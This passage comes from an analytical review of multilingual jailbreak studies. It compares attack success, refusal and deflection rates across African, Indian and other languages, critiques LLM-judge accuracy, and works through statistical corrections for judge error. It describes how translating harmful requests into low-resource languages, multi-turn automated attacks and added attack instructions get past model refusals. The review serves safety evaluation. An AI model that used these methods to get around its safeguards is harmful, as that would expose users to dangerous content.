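| Average | 15.8% → 17.2% | 78.1% → 62.7% | 6.1% → 20.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.9% → 38.1% | 56.3% → 17.8% | 3.8% → 44.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% → 9.3% | 90.7% → 83.1% | 3.5% → 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% → 32.6% | 81.0% → 43.4% | 5.0% → 24.0% |
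| Grok-4 | 23.1% → 9.0% | 72.1% → 78.7% | 4.8% → 12.3% |

On average, the ASR hardly changes, while refusals fall by 15 percentage points and deflections more than triple. GPT-3.5 looks slightly safer in the African languages by ASR alone, although it refuses less than a third as often. Of the 16 models in the full table, 14 refused less often in the African languages and 10 had a higher ASR. The individual African rates average 16.7%, 63.5% and 19.8%, which differ slightly from the published averages but show the same pattern.

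The small change in the average ASR depends heavily on the choice of requests. Akinode and colleagues published separate results for each set of requests for nine models. Averaging these over the same six languages gives the following rates.

| Request set | ASR, English | ASR, African languages | Deflection, English | Deflection, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translations | 5.8% | 15.3% | 1.8% | 9.8% |
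| Adapted to African settings | 17.0% | 20.5% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Written in Nigeria | 22.5% | 20.0% | 7.7% | 22.9% |

For direct translations, the ASR nearly triples. For the requests written in Nigeria, it is slightly lower in the African languages than in English, which may be partly due to how the researchers selected these requests. They removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused in English and then translated the rest. This raises the English ASR, because a model tends to fail on the remaining requests in English. The same model may fail on different requests in Igbo, so the filter needn't raise the Igbo rate as much.

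The direct translations did not go through this filter, so they are the better set for comparing languages. The results on them suggest that the headline change of 1.4 points understates the difference. With 100 requests per language, the figures for individual models are imprecise, but some gaps are clear. GPT-4o's ASR on this set was 3% in English (95% interval 0 to 7%) and 22% in Amharic (14 to 30%).

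Akinode and colleagues also conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable, because the adapted requests have higher ASRs than the direct translations. But adaptation roughly triples the ASR in English too, and it can change the information requested. In the published example, a request for a guide to cheating became a question about how schools cheat, which a model might reasonably answer.

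Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in an English collection that others had used for a large comparison of attacks. Of its ten requests about political activities, one clearly asked for something the company's policy prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. A high ASR on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe in any language.

### What deflections conceal

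The safety implications of a high deflection rate are less clear. The instructions to GPT-4.1 define a deflection as an irrelevant, incomplete or evasive response, so the label can also cover a polite refusal or an answer cut short by the token limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful English requests, and a failure to understand English is very unlikely to explain this. Reasoning models had a limit of 2,000 tokens, including their reasoning, which may have left some answers unfinished.

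Incomprehension seems to account for much of the rise in the African languages. *TukaBench* includes 100 harmless requests, which give a model no obvious reason to be evasive. Across the eight models with published results, the average deflection rate on these requests was 12.6% in English and 27.9% in the six African languages. Yoruba had the highest rate, at 38%.

Akinode and colleagues provide some evidence of what the models would have done if they had understood the requests. They mixed English into the requests written in Nigeria, as bilingual speakers often do, and deflections fell for 10 of 12 models. For GPT-4o, deflections fell by 8.6 points and the ASR fell by 1.7 points, so better understanding led mainly to refusals. For Gemini 3.1, deflections fell by 50.9 points and the ASR rose by 24.1 points, so about half of the change was towards harmful answers. No single rule for counting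 deflections as safe or unsafe would therefore suit both models.

*TukaBench* also tests an automated attack that makes up to seven attempts per request and stops as soon as the judge reports a success. With this attack, GPT-4o's ASR on the direct translations into Amharic rose from 22% to 69%. The attack may well be effective, but some of the rise could come from the extra attempts and the extra opportunities for judge error. A baseline that sends each unaltered request seven times would help separate these effects.

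### Agreement between judges and people

To check the judge, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers label 1,500 responses, which were five models' answers to the same 50 requests in six languages. Three people labelled each response independently, and the majority label served as the reference. The table gives the human labels and how often three judge models agreed with them.

| Language | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected | GPT-4.1 agrees | Gemini 3.5 agrees | Opus 5 agrees |
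|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 47.6% | 42.8% | 9.6% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 41.6% | 36.4% | 22.0% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 34.4% | 26.8% | 38.8% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 26.8% | 51.2% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 21.6% | 15.2% | 63.2% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

Amharic has both the lowest ASR and the lowest refusal rate of the six languages. Agreement varies less between languages when the judge is Gemini 3.5 or Opus 5 than when it is GPT-4.1, but it is lowest for Amharic with all three judges.

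Akinode and colleagues suspect that Amharic's script, which tokenizers split finely, makes the language harder for judges. Another possible explanation is that deflected responses are difficult to label. In the table, agreement with GPT-4.1 falls in exactly the order in which deflections rise. The human annotators had difficulty too, with all three choosing different labels for 36 of the 250 Amharic responses, compared with 4 to 14 in each of the other languages.

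Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's skill. The agreement figures leave out the 36 Amharic responses without a majority label. At least 122 of the other 214 (57%) were deflections, even if the published Amharic shares count all 36 as deflections. A rule that labeled every Amharic response a deflection would therefore have agreed with the annotators at least as often as GPT-4.1 did.

A judge's errors can change an ASR only if they confuse harmful responses with other responses, so mistaking a refusal for a deflection leaves the rate unchanged. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which tests models in Indian languages, found consistently higher agreement between its judge and people when they used two labels instead of a finer scale. GPT-4.1 would probably also agree with people more often if refusals and deflections shared a label.

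GPT-4.1 seems to miss many harmful responses, however. The annotators labelled 34% of GPT-5.2's Hausa responses as jailbroken, while GPT-4.1's labels gave that model a Hausa ASR of at most 9.6% on each of the three request sets. The 50 requests in the annotated sample may have been unusually effective, although Akinode and colleagues call the sample representative. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators on 75% of these responses, which is about what we would expect if it had labelled only 10% of them as jailbroken. If so, the published African-language ASRs are too low. The researchers did not collect human labels for the English responses, so we don't know whether the English ASR is too low by a similar amount.

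Evidence from other studies is mixed. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tests whether models will write misinformation, judges agreed with annotators more than 85% of the time in most languages, but notably less often in Igbo. *When Safety Speaks a Language* reports average agreement of about 94% on its harmful and harmless labels. *IndicSafe* gives a single agreement statistic for all its languages, which could hide low agreement in some of them. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), some other studies rely on agreement figures from English or make no comparison with human labels.

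### Correcting for judge errors

If a tester knows how often the judge errs in each language, simple algebra can correct the ASR. Two error rates are needed. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and specificity, $Sp$, is the share of all other responses that it correctly does not label harmful. With one response per request and a true rate of $\alpha$, the expected observed rate is

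$$p = Se \cdot \alpha + (1 - Sp)(1 - \alpha)$$

The first term covers harmful responses that the judge catches, and the second covers false alarms. Collecting the terms in $\alpha$ gives $p = \alpha(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The following example uses invented error rates and an observed ASR of 20% in both languages.

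| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ASR | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Calculation | 0.18 / 0.93 | 0.05 / 0.55 |
| Corrected ASR | 19.4% | 9.1% |

Of 1,000 responses in language B, about 91 are harmful. The judge correctly flags 64 of them and wrongly flags 136 of the other 909, for a total of 200 flagged responses. About two thirds of the flagged responses are therefore harmless. The model is actually about half as likely to give a harmful response in B as in A.

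The correction can also raise a rate. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.99 misses most harmful responses but rarely flags a harmless one. With that judge, an observed ASR of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 23%. The Hausa labels from *TukaBench* suggest errors of this kind.

Correcting an observed ASR for judge error requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, not just its overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second, so the expected observed rates are 46% and 60%. *TukaBench* reports only three-way agreement, so readers cannot correct its ASRs from the published tables.

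### What the correction assumes

The formula requires $Se + Sp > 1$, meaning the judge does better than chance. It also treats the human labels as correct, a strong assumption for Amharic, where the annotators often disagreed. With several attempts per request, the error rates must describe the whole procedure, because a judge that is accurate on single responses can still produce many false successes over 50 attempts.

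The judge must also make errors at the same rates on the tested responses as on the labelled sample. The rates can differ if the sample contains unusually difficult cases. An impossible result, such as a negative unsafe rate, can reveal the problem. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that language-model judges tended to label safe responses as unsafe, and they reported overall unsafe rates of 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. If a labelled sample put such a judge's specificity at 0.80, the judge should flag about 20% of responses even from a perfectly safe model, and the formula would turn both reported rates negative. A tester would then have good reason to doubt that the sample's error rates apply to the full set of responses.

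Error rates can differ between languages as well. If a tester used language A's error rates for both languages in the example, both corrected ASRs would be 19.4%, and the real difference would disappear. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same mistake in comparisons between models. The resulting bias grows in proportion to $1/(Se + Sp - 1)$, so it is worst with weak judges. In a test on biology questions, using the same error rates for two models reversed which one appeared more accurate. In some of Fiedler's simulations, this kind of correction was less accurate than no correction.

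A tester who measures a judge's error rates separately for each language can correct for the judge's errors without knowing their cause. If a judge misses harmful content in Amharic because its tokenizer splits the text into single bytes, those misses lower its measured sensitivity, and the correction accounts for them. But the correction cannot account for harmful content that a token cap removed, because the annotators see the same truncated response as the judge.

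Human labels in every language are expensive, and small samples leave wide margins of error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \hat\alpha^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of tested responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses with human labels. Suppose the tester in the example has 500 test responses per language and human labels for another 100 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The corrected ASR for language A is then 19.4%, plus or minus about 4.5 points. For language B it is 9.1%, plus or minus about 13 points, so even a twofold difference between the two languages could be due to chance.

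About three quarters of the variance for language B comes from uncertainty about the specificity. Labelling more harmless responses would therefore narrow the margin more than labelling more harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, then using the estimated error rates to decide how many responses of each kind to label.

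## What attack studies have found across languages

Published attack success rates (ASRs) for translated requests range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the models, the requests and the definition of success, so two rates are comparable only if their studies are similar in these respects.

### The 79% and the threefold rate

The two best-known studies, both from 2023, tested the same version of GPT-4. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated the 520 harmful requests of AdvBench into twelve languages. They translated GPT-4's responses back into English, and people labelled each one as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear. Unclear responses are close to what later studies call deflections.

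| Language | Engaged (success) | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The widely cited 79% is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of the first four languages. The average success rate for a single one of these languages was 35%. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84%, so the successful requests overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance.

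Allowing four attempts in English as well would close little of the gap, because four independent attempts at 1% each would succeed about 4% of the time, while Zulu alone reached 53%. Pooling attempts matters more for the claim that translation matches or beats the best attacks of the time, because a widely shared English attack prompt succeeded on 55.8% of requests with one attempt each, a higher rate than any single low-resource language achieved.

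The pooled 79% is easy to misread as the rate for each low-resource language. Yong (2024), in a plain-language summary with the same title, first says that translation into languages "such as Zulu" works nearly 80% of the time, and only later explains that this figure combines several languages. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), contrasts the 79% with rates below 15% for high-resource languages, but the 15% is an upper limit for single languages. The pooled rate for four high-resource languages was 11%, so the gap between the pooled rates is real.

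GPT-4 refused 81% of the Bengali requests, even though its tokenizer splits Bengali heavily (a token premium of 5.9). The four languages with the highest attack success rates all use the Latin alphabet.

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models gave unsafe responses about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. They built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. GPT-4 judged English translations of the responses as safe, unsafe or invalid. For ChatGPT, the unsafe rate averaged 14.9% in low-resource languages and 4.3% in high-resource ones. For GPT-4, the averages were 10.2% and 3.6%.

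The high-resource average excludes English, where the unsafe rates were only 0.6% and 1.0%, or two and three responses. A comparison with English would have given a much larger but very imprecise ratio. ChatGPT's low-resource average depends heavily on Bengali, at 28.3%. Swahili and Javanese average 8.3%, well below the 18.1% for Thai, which has more training text. The threefold pattern did not appear in every model. Vicuna's unsafe rate fell from 57% in English to 29% in the low-resource languages, where 62% of its responses were invalid.

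Deng and colleagues also calculated a pooled rate of 22.9% for GPT-4 across three low-resource languages, far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues found. The choice of languages seems to be the main reason, because the two studies mostly agree on the languages they share. GPT-4's rates were 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali, 3.7% and 3.5% in Arabic, and 1.0% in English in both studies. This agreement is reassuring because the studies used different requests, translations and judges. The largest exception is Thai, at 10.4% and 5.1%.

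Deng and colleagues also report a figure of 79% for GPT-4, but it measures something different. They added an English attack instruction to every request and counted a success if GPT-4 gave an unsafe response in any of the nine languages. With this instruction, resource level made little difference. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate was 82% in high-resource languages and 79% in low-resource ones.

### Longer conversations and stronger attacks

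*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations instead of single requests. An automated attacker held five-turn conversations with six models: four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. The attacker wrote in English, and software translated its messages and the models' responses. A conversation counted as a success if Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the English translations, judged any response unsafe.

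| Success rate | English | Spanish | French | German | Arabic | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | 23.6% | 22.8% | 24.4% | 27.7% | 34.3% | 38.3% | 42.2% |
| After five turns | 40.9% | 44.7% | 48.5% | 53.0% | 59.0% | 65.8% | 71.1% |

The published average for languages in non-Latin scripts is 68.46%, compared with 40.93% for English. That average covers only Hindi and Japanese, although the study also puts Arabic in this group. Including Arabic lowers the average to 65.3%.

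Longer conversations raised the rates in every language, but the ratio of the Japanese rate to the English rate barely changed, from 1.8 after one turn to 1.7 after five. Japanese had the highest rates, and a shortage of training text is a poor explanation because Japanese has plenty of text on the web. The Llama models' lack of official support for Japanese may have contributed, but Mistral Large 2 and Command R+ also had much higher rates in Japanese than in English.

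The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. When Singhania and colleagues replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, the rates fell to between a fifth and a quarter of their previous values. Their manual review suggested that Llama Guard missed many unsafe responses. Both judges rated languages in non-Latin scripts as less safe, so the direction of the gap is more reliable than its size.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared plain requests with two kinds of attack in ten languages. GPT-4o judged the responses in their original language. Native speakers checked 100 responses per language, except in Swahili. The table averages the rates for 200 HarmBench requests over four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu).

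| High-resource → low-resource | Plain requests | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% → 6% | 56% → 60% | 21% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% → 3% | 8% → 15% | 23% → 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% → 40% | 60% → 43% | 43% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% → 50% | 65% → 38% | 93% → 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4% → 30% | 54% → 39% | 97% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14% → 36% | 70% → 27% | 95% → 72% |

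The researchers conclude that high-resource languages are safer on plain requests but more vulnerable under attack. The reversal is clear in the three smaller open models. Llama 70B shows it with only one of the attacks, and the two commercial models do not show it. For example, attack B succeeded against GPT-4o 15% of the time in English and 82% of the time in Bengali.

Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow an unusual attack prompt better in languages they know well. The study's method of counting invalid responses would add to this effect. The researchers report only unsafe responses, and every HarmBench rate is a multiple of 0.5 points, which means the denominator is always the full 200 requests. Nonsense responses in Telugu therefore lower a model's unsafe rate, and attack prompts may produce more nonsense than plain requests do.

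The same study describes English as one of the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet 4. On plain HarmBench requests, the model gave 12 unsafe responses out of 200 in English, the same as in Swahili, and between 3 and 10 in the other languages. On AdvBench, its rate of unsafe responses in English was 0.4%, in the middle of a range from 0% to 1.5%. The HarmBench result may reflect a few borderline requests, and the pattern does not hold under the attacks. With attack B, Claude gave no unsafe responses in English, while 47.5% of its Swahili responses were labeled unsafe, though no native speaker checked the judge's Swahili labels.

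### Answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

*Minionese*, the benchmark in 18 languages, reports the highest attack success rates for plain translation. Ifebi and colleagues sent 385 AdvBench requests to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted every coherent response as a success unless WildGuard, a safety classifier, labelled its English translation a refusal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate averaged about 8% in the five languages with the most training text, but was 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba.

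These figures show that the model almost never refused, but not that its answers were harmful. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Llama model in Yoruba with different requests. The model refused none of them, as in *Minionese*, but native speakers judged only 11% of its responses harmful and found that it had understood only 8% of the requests.

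Anyanwu and colleagues used 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, more than half of them newly written for Nigerian settings. Two native speakers per language labelled the responses for harm and, separately, for comprehension. The rates below list English first, then Yoruba, and are based on about 120 responses per model and language.

| Model | Refused | Harmful | Understood |
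|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% → 55% | 13% → 6% | 98% → 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% → 1% | 18% → 41% | 50% → 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% → 0% | 16% → 31% | 74% → 31% |
| Aya 101 | 5% → 0% | 60% → 25% | 68% → 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% → 0% | 34% → 11% | 82% → 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% → 1% | 13% → 1% | 99% → 8% |

Qwen3 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in Yoruba, at 1%, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused only 1%. Gemini's low ASR is much better evidence of safety, because Gemini understood 92% of the requests and refused more than half. GPT-4o mini understood most of the requests, refused almost none, and had the highest rate of harmful responses.

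A model is therefore likely to do the most harm in languages it understands well enough to answer but in which it rarely refuses. This would explain why a lower resource level raises the ASR in some studies and lowers it in others. The Nigerian Pidgin results fit this account. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, and five of the six models understood it better than Yoruba. The ASR was higher than in English for four of the six models in Pidgin, but for only two in Yoruba.

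The comprehension labels also have problems. GPT-4o mini was labelled as understanding only 50% of the English requests, which is surely too low. It refused 47%, so the annotators may have labelled many of its refusals as failures to understand, though they evidently did not do this for Gemini. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B has more responses labelled harmful than requests labelled understood. It sometimes repeated the request word for word, and a repeated insult could count as harmful even if the model did not understand it.

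*Minionese* also reports a sharp change in model behavior between the second resource tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). The researchers combined each language with four ways of presenting the request and classified how the model mostly behaved in each combination. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the second-tier combinations and 31% of the third-tier ones, which appears to be a fall from 12 combinations to 5, out of 16 per tier. The change goes in the same direction for all three models, but how sharp it is depends on a few languages and on where the researchers drew the line between tiers.

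Attack studies also found that changing a request's script has opposite effects in different languages. When Ifebi and colleagues converted Korean, Chinese and Hindi requests to Latin letters, attacks on Llama succeeded between 97% and 99% of the time. They counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, so these rates could include many answers to requests that Llama could not read.

Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin script should change little except its accents. Yet the attack success rate against Qwen in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0% after the conversion, which is hard to explain by script. The zeros also conflict with the published figure that Aya mostly complied in 95% of the lowest-tier combinations. That would be 19 of 20, but the success rate against Aya was 0% in at least two of them. Until someone explains these discrepancies, the script result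 is weaker evidence than the results for ordinary translation.

### When translation quality is controlled

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tried to remove the effect of poor translation. They machine-translated MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, translated them back into English, and kept only the 47 requests whose back-translations were closest to the originals. They tested seven commercial models and manually labelled the responses as harmful, safe or unrelated.

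Harmful responses were rare, and only DeepSeek's rate exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Language significantly affected the mix of the three labels (p < 0.001), but its effect on harmful responses alone was not significant (p = 0.089). The researchers conclude that language influences whether a model gives an irrelevant answer but not whether it gives a harmful one.

That conclusion is too strong. A p-value of 0.089 with 47 requests does not rule out a modest effect, and English had the lowest harmful rate for every model. The filter may also have favoured simple requests, which translate well. The study does show that these models rarely gave harmful answers to well-translated single requests.

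This does not show that models have improved since 2023, although Marx and Dunaiski present it as a large improvement. They compare it with ChatGPT's 83% harmful rate in Swahili, which Deng and colleagues measured with an added attack instruction. For plain Swahili requests, ChatGPT's rate was 7.9%.

In multi-turn conversations, language did significantly affect the rate of harmful responses, which was lowest in the least-resourced languages. With automated translation, the average rate was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Swahili, 49% in isiZulu and 46% in isiXhosa. Unrelated answers were more common in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Singhania and colleagues found the opposite pattern for harmful responses, but their languages all have far more training text than isiXhosa.

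Marx and Dunaiski blame translation quality, which correlated strongly with attack success (r = 0.87 to 0.92). But they tested only four translated languages, and software tends to translate badly into the same languages that models understand badly. They also cite native-speaking human attackers, who raised success rates by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Yet human attackers also raised the English rate by 15 points, where there was nothing to translate, so most of the improvement could come from people adapting to the model's answers.

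Other tests suggest that translation quality matters less for better-resourced languages. When Deng and colleagues replaced human translations with machine ones, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%. Singhania and colleagues found little difference between human and machine translations in Italian, Arabic and Thai. In Bengali, machine translation lowered the first-turn success rate by less than five percentage points.

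### Which rates are comparable

The table gives results for single requests with no attack beyond translation, except in the multi-turn row.

| Study | Models | Languages | Success criterion and judge | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | English and 12 others | Engages with the request; people | English 1%, Zulu 53%, four languages pooled 79% |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | English and 9 others | Unsafe; GPT-4, from English translations | GPT-4: English 1%, high-resource 4%, low-resource 10% |
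| Singhania and colleagues (multi-turn) | Six, mostly open | English and 6 others | Any unsafe response in five turns; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from English translations | English 41%, non-Latin scripts 65% |
| Atil and colleagues | Two commercial, four open | English and 9 others | Unsafe; GPT-4o, in the original language | GPT-4o: high-resource 4%, low-resource 6%. Llama 3.1 8B: 11%, 50% |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Three open, 7–8B | English and 17 others | Not a refusal; WildGuard, from English translations | Llama 3.1 8B: top tier 8%, Yoruba 100% |
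| Marx and Dunaiski | Seven commercial | English and 4 others | Harmful; people | At most 10%, except DeepSeek (up to 17%) |
| Anyanwu and colleagues | Six, open and commercial | English, Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin | Harmful; native speakers | Average: English 26%, Yoruba 19%, Pidgin 31% |

The criterion makes the largest difference in languages that a model barely understands, as in the translation test by Nguyen and colleagues. It should matter less in better-resourced languages, where most responses are clear refusals or clear answers. The choice of model also matters a great deal. Atil and colleagues used the same requests and judge for each model, and the unsafe rate on plain Bengali requests was 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for Llama 3.1 8B.

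### The gap in recent frontier models

The gap has nearly closed in the leading commercial models for single requests in languages with a moderate amount of training text. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the unsafe rates in low- and high-resource languages differed by no more than 1%. The low-resource group was again Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so the result provides little evidence about languages such as Amharic or Yoruba.

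MultiJail has also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests. Singhania and colleagues suspected this because models refused 49% of opening messages from MultiJail but only 12% of those people wrote for their study. The MultiJail requests were more direct, though, which would also make them easier to refuse.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found a similar pattern on a newer set of requests in English and three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores of 1.00 both in English and on the full set, though harder requests might reveal a gap. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the full set than in English. Because a quarter of the full set is in English, this figure understates the difference between English and the other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, so its average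 in the other three languages must have been about 0.49.

Some open models still have clear gaps between languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* measured attack success rates with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, which makes truncation much less likely than a limit of 512 does. Olmo-32B's rate was 3.0% in Chinese, 7.8% in Amharic and 25.1% in Bengali. Amharic normally has a much higher token premium than Bengali, so the premium does not predict this order. Qwen-27B's rates were below 1% in all three languages.

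A gap remains most clearly in African languages. In *TukaBench*, the ASR in those languages was a few points higher than in English for GPT-5.2 and more than twice as high for Claude Haiku 4.5. Results under attack are scarcer and older than results on plain requests. Atil and colleagues found large differences under attack for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, but these may not hold for newer models. Near-zero gaps on plain requests are not enough to settle this, because GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also had small gaps until the attacks were added.

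## Whether uneven splitting itself makes models less safe

Models refuse less often in several languages that tokenizers split finely, and the splitting may be part of the reason. A model learns, mostly from English examples, that certain words signal harm. The Amharic word for an explosive, ፈንጂ, has three characters and nine bytes, so a tokenizer with no merges for the script turns it into nine tokens, none of which means anything alone. If the model fails to combine them into the concept it associates with danger, it has no cue to refuse. Shah and colleagues proposed this fragmentation hypothesis to explain their sycophancy results.

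The rival explanation is a shortage of training data. A tokenizer splits Amharic finely because its training text contained little Amharic, and the model is usually trained on similar text. The model's training data therefore contains few Amharic sentences about explosives, and even fewer refusals to discuss them. If this shortage explains why the model rarely refuses in Amharic, encoding every Amharic word as one token would not change the refusal rate.

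Both explanations could be partly right. Splitting could also make a model worse at the language overall, so that it mostly deflects. It would be more worrying if a model understood a finely split request well enough to answer it but didn't recognise that it should refuse.

### Why a correlation cannot separate them

Suppose the amount of training text in a language correlates at −0.8 with fertility and at −0.8 with the rate of unsafe responses. In a simple linear model with no other connection between them, fertility and unsafe responses then correlate at (−0.8) × (−0.8) = 0.64, although splitting has no effect at all. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which removes the part that training text explains:

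$$r_{FU \cdot D} = \frac{r_{FU} - r_{FD}\, r_{UD}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{FD}^2)(1 - r_{UD}^2)}}$$

Here $F$ is fertility, $U$ is the unsafe rate, and $D$ is the amount of training text. In this example the result is zero, which is correct.

But outside researchers rarely know $D$, so they usually substitute a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. If that share correlates at 0.8 with the true amount, its correlations with fertility and the unsafe rate are only −0.64 each, and the partial correlation is 0.39. An imperfect control can therefore make splitting appear to have an effect when it has none.

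Shah and colleagues used a rank correlation between fertility and sycophancy and did not control for training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports a similar relationship for knowledge questions, with higher fertility accompanying lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of ten models and five subjects. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them. The paper acknowledges that the relationship probably combines a direct effect of tokenization with the effect of scarce training data.

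The relationship can even reverse. *TokEval* (2026) compares tokenizers by how well models predict text, measured in bits per byte. Among the 31 languages in the training data, finer splitting of the same language went with worse prediction. But across 215 languages, 184 of them absent from the training data, tokenizers that split more finely went with better prediction, possibly because a model has seen single letters and bytes in other languages but has rarely seen the longer tokens. Results for Hindi may therefore be a poor guide to languages that a model has barely seen.

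The attack studies also include clear exceptions to the fragmentation pattern. In tests by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 refused most requests in heavily split Bengali but few in Zulu, which uses Latin letters. Heavy splitting is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to fail to refuse.

### Amharic, Odia and unknown tokens

Akinode and colleagues suggest that models deflect so many Amharic requests in *TukaBench* because of the language's script. Amharic has about as much training text as Hausa but is the only language in the benchmark that doesn't use Latin letters. The researchers did not test this explanation, for instance by trying a different tokenizer.

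Their own results give some reason to doubt it. Across the nine models with separate figures for each request set, the average deflection rate for direct translations was 7% in Amharic and 9% in Hausa. For the requests written in Nigeria, the averages were 37% and 17%. Tokenizers split Amharic finely in both sets, so splitting alone can't explain why Amharic's rate is much higher than Hausa's in only one of them. The local content or the wording of the Amharic versions must matter too, perhaps in combination with the splitting.

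*IndicSafe*, which includes a direct check on tokenizers, tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. On average, a model's responses to all 12 versions of a prompt received the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. This is a strict standard, because even if each response had an independent 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would receive it only about 12% of the time. Still, Odia, Kannada and Punjabi had noticeably more refusals and ambiguous responses than Hindi and Marathi.

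The researchers ran 5,000 prompts through two tokenizers to check for gaps in script coverage and found no unknown tokens in any language. They conclude that such gaps are unlikely to explain the differences, which leaves mainly how finely each tokenizer splits the text.

However, the two tokenizers came from IndicBERT and XLM-R, which were not among the ten models tested. A byte-level tokenizer would also pass this check no matter how finely it split a language, as Mistral's Tekken does with Odia. The check therefore rules out text that a tokenizer can't represent, but it doesn't test the fragmentation hypothesis.

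The cap on response length may account for some of the ambiguous labels. The researchers limited responses to 200 tokens and told human annotators to label incomplete responses as ambiguous. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 200 tokens of Odia hold about as much content as 40 tokens of English, so a model could receive more ambiguous labels in Odia simply because the cap cut off its answers.

### Does the harm signal survive splitting?

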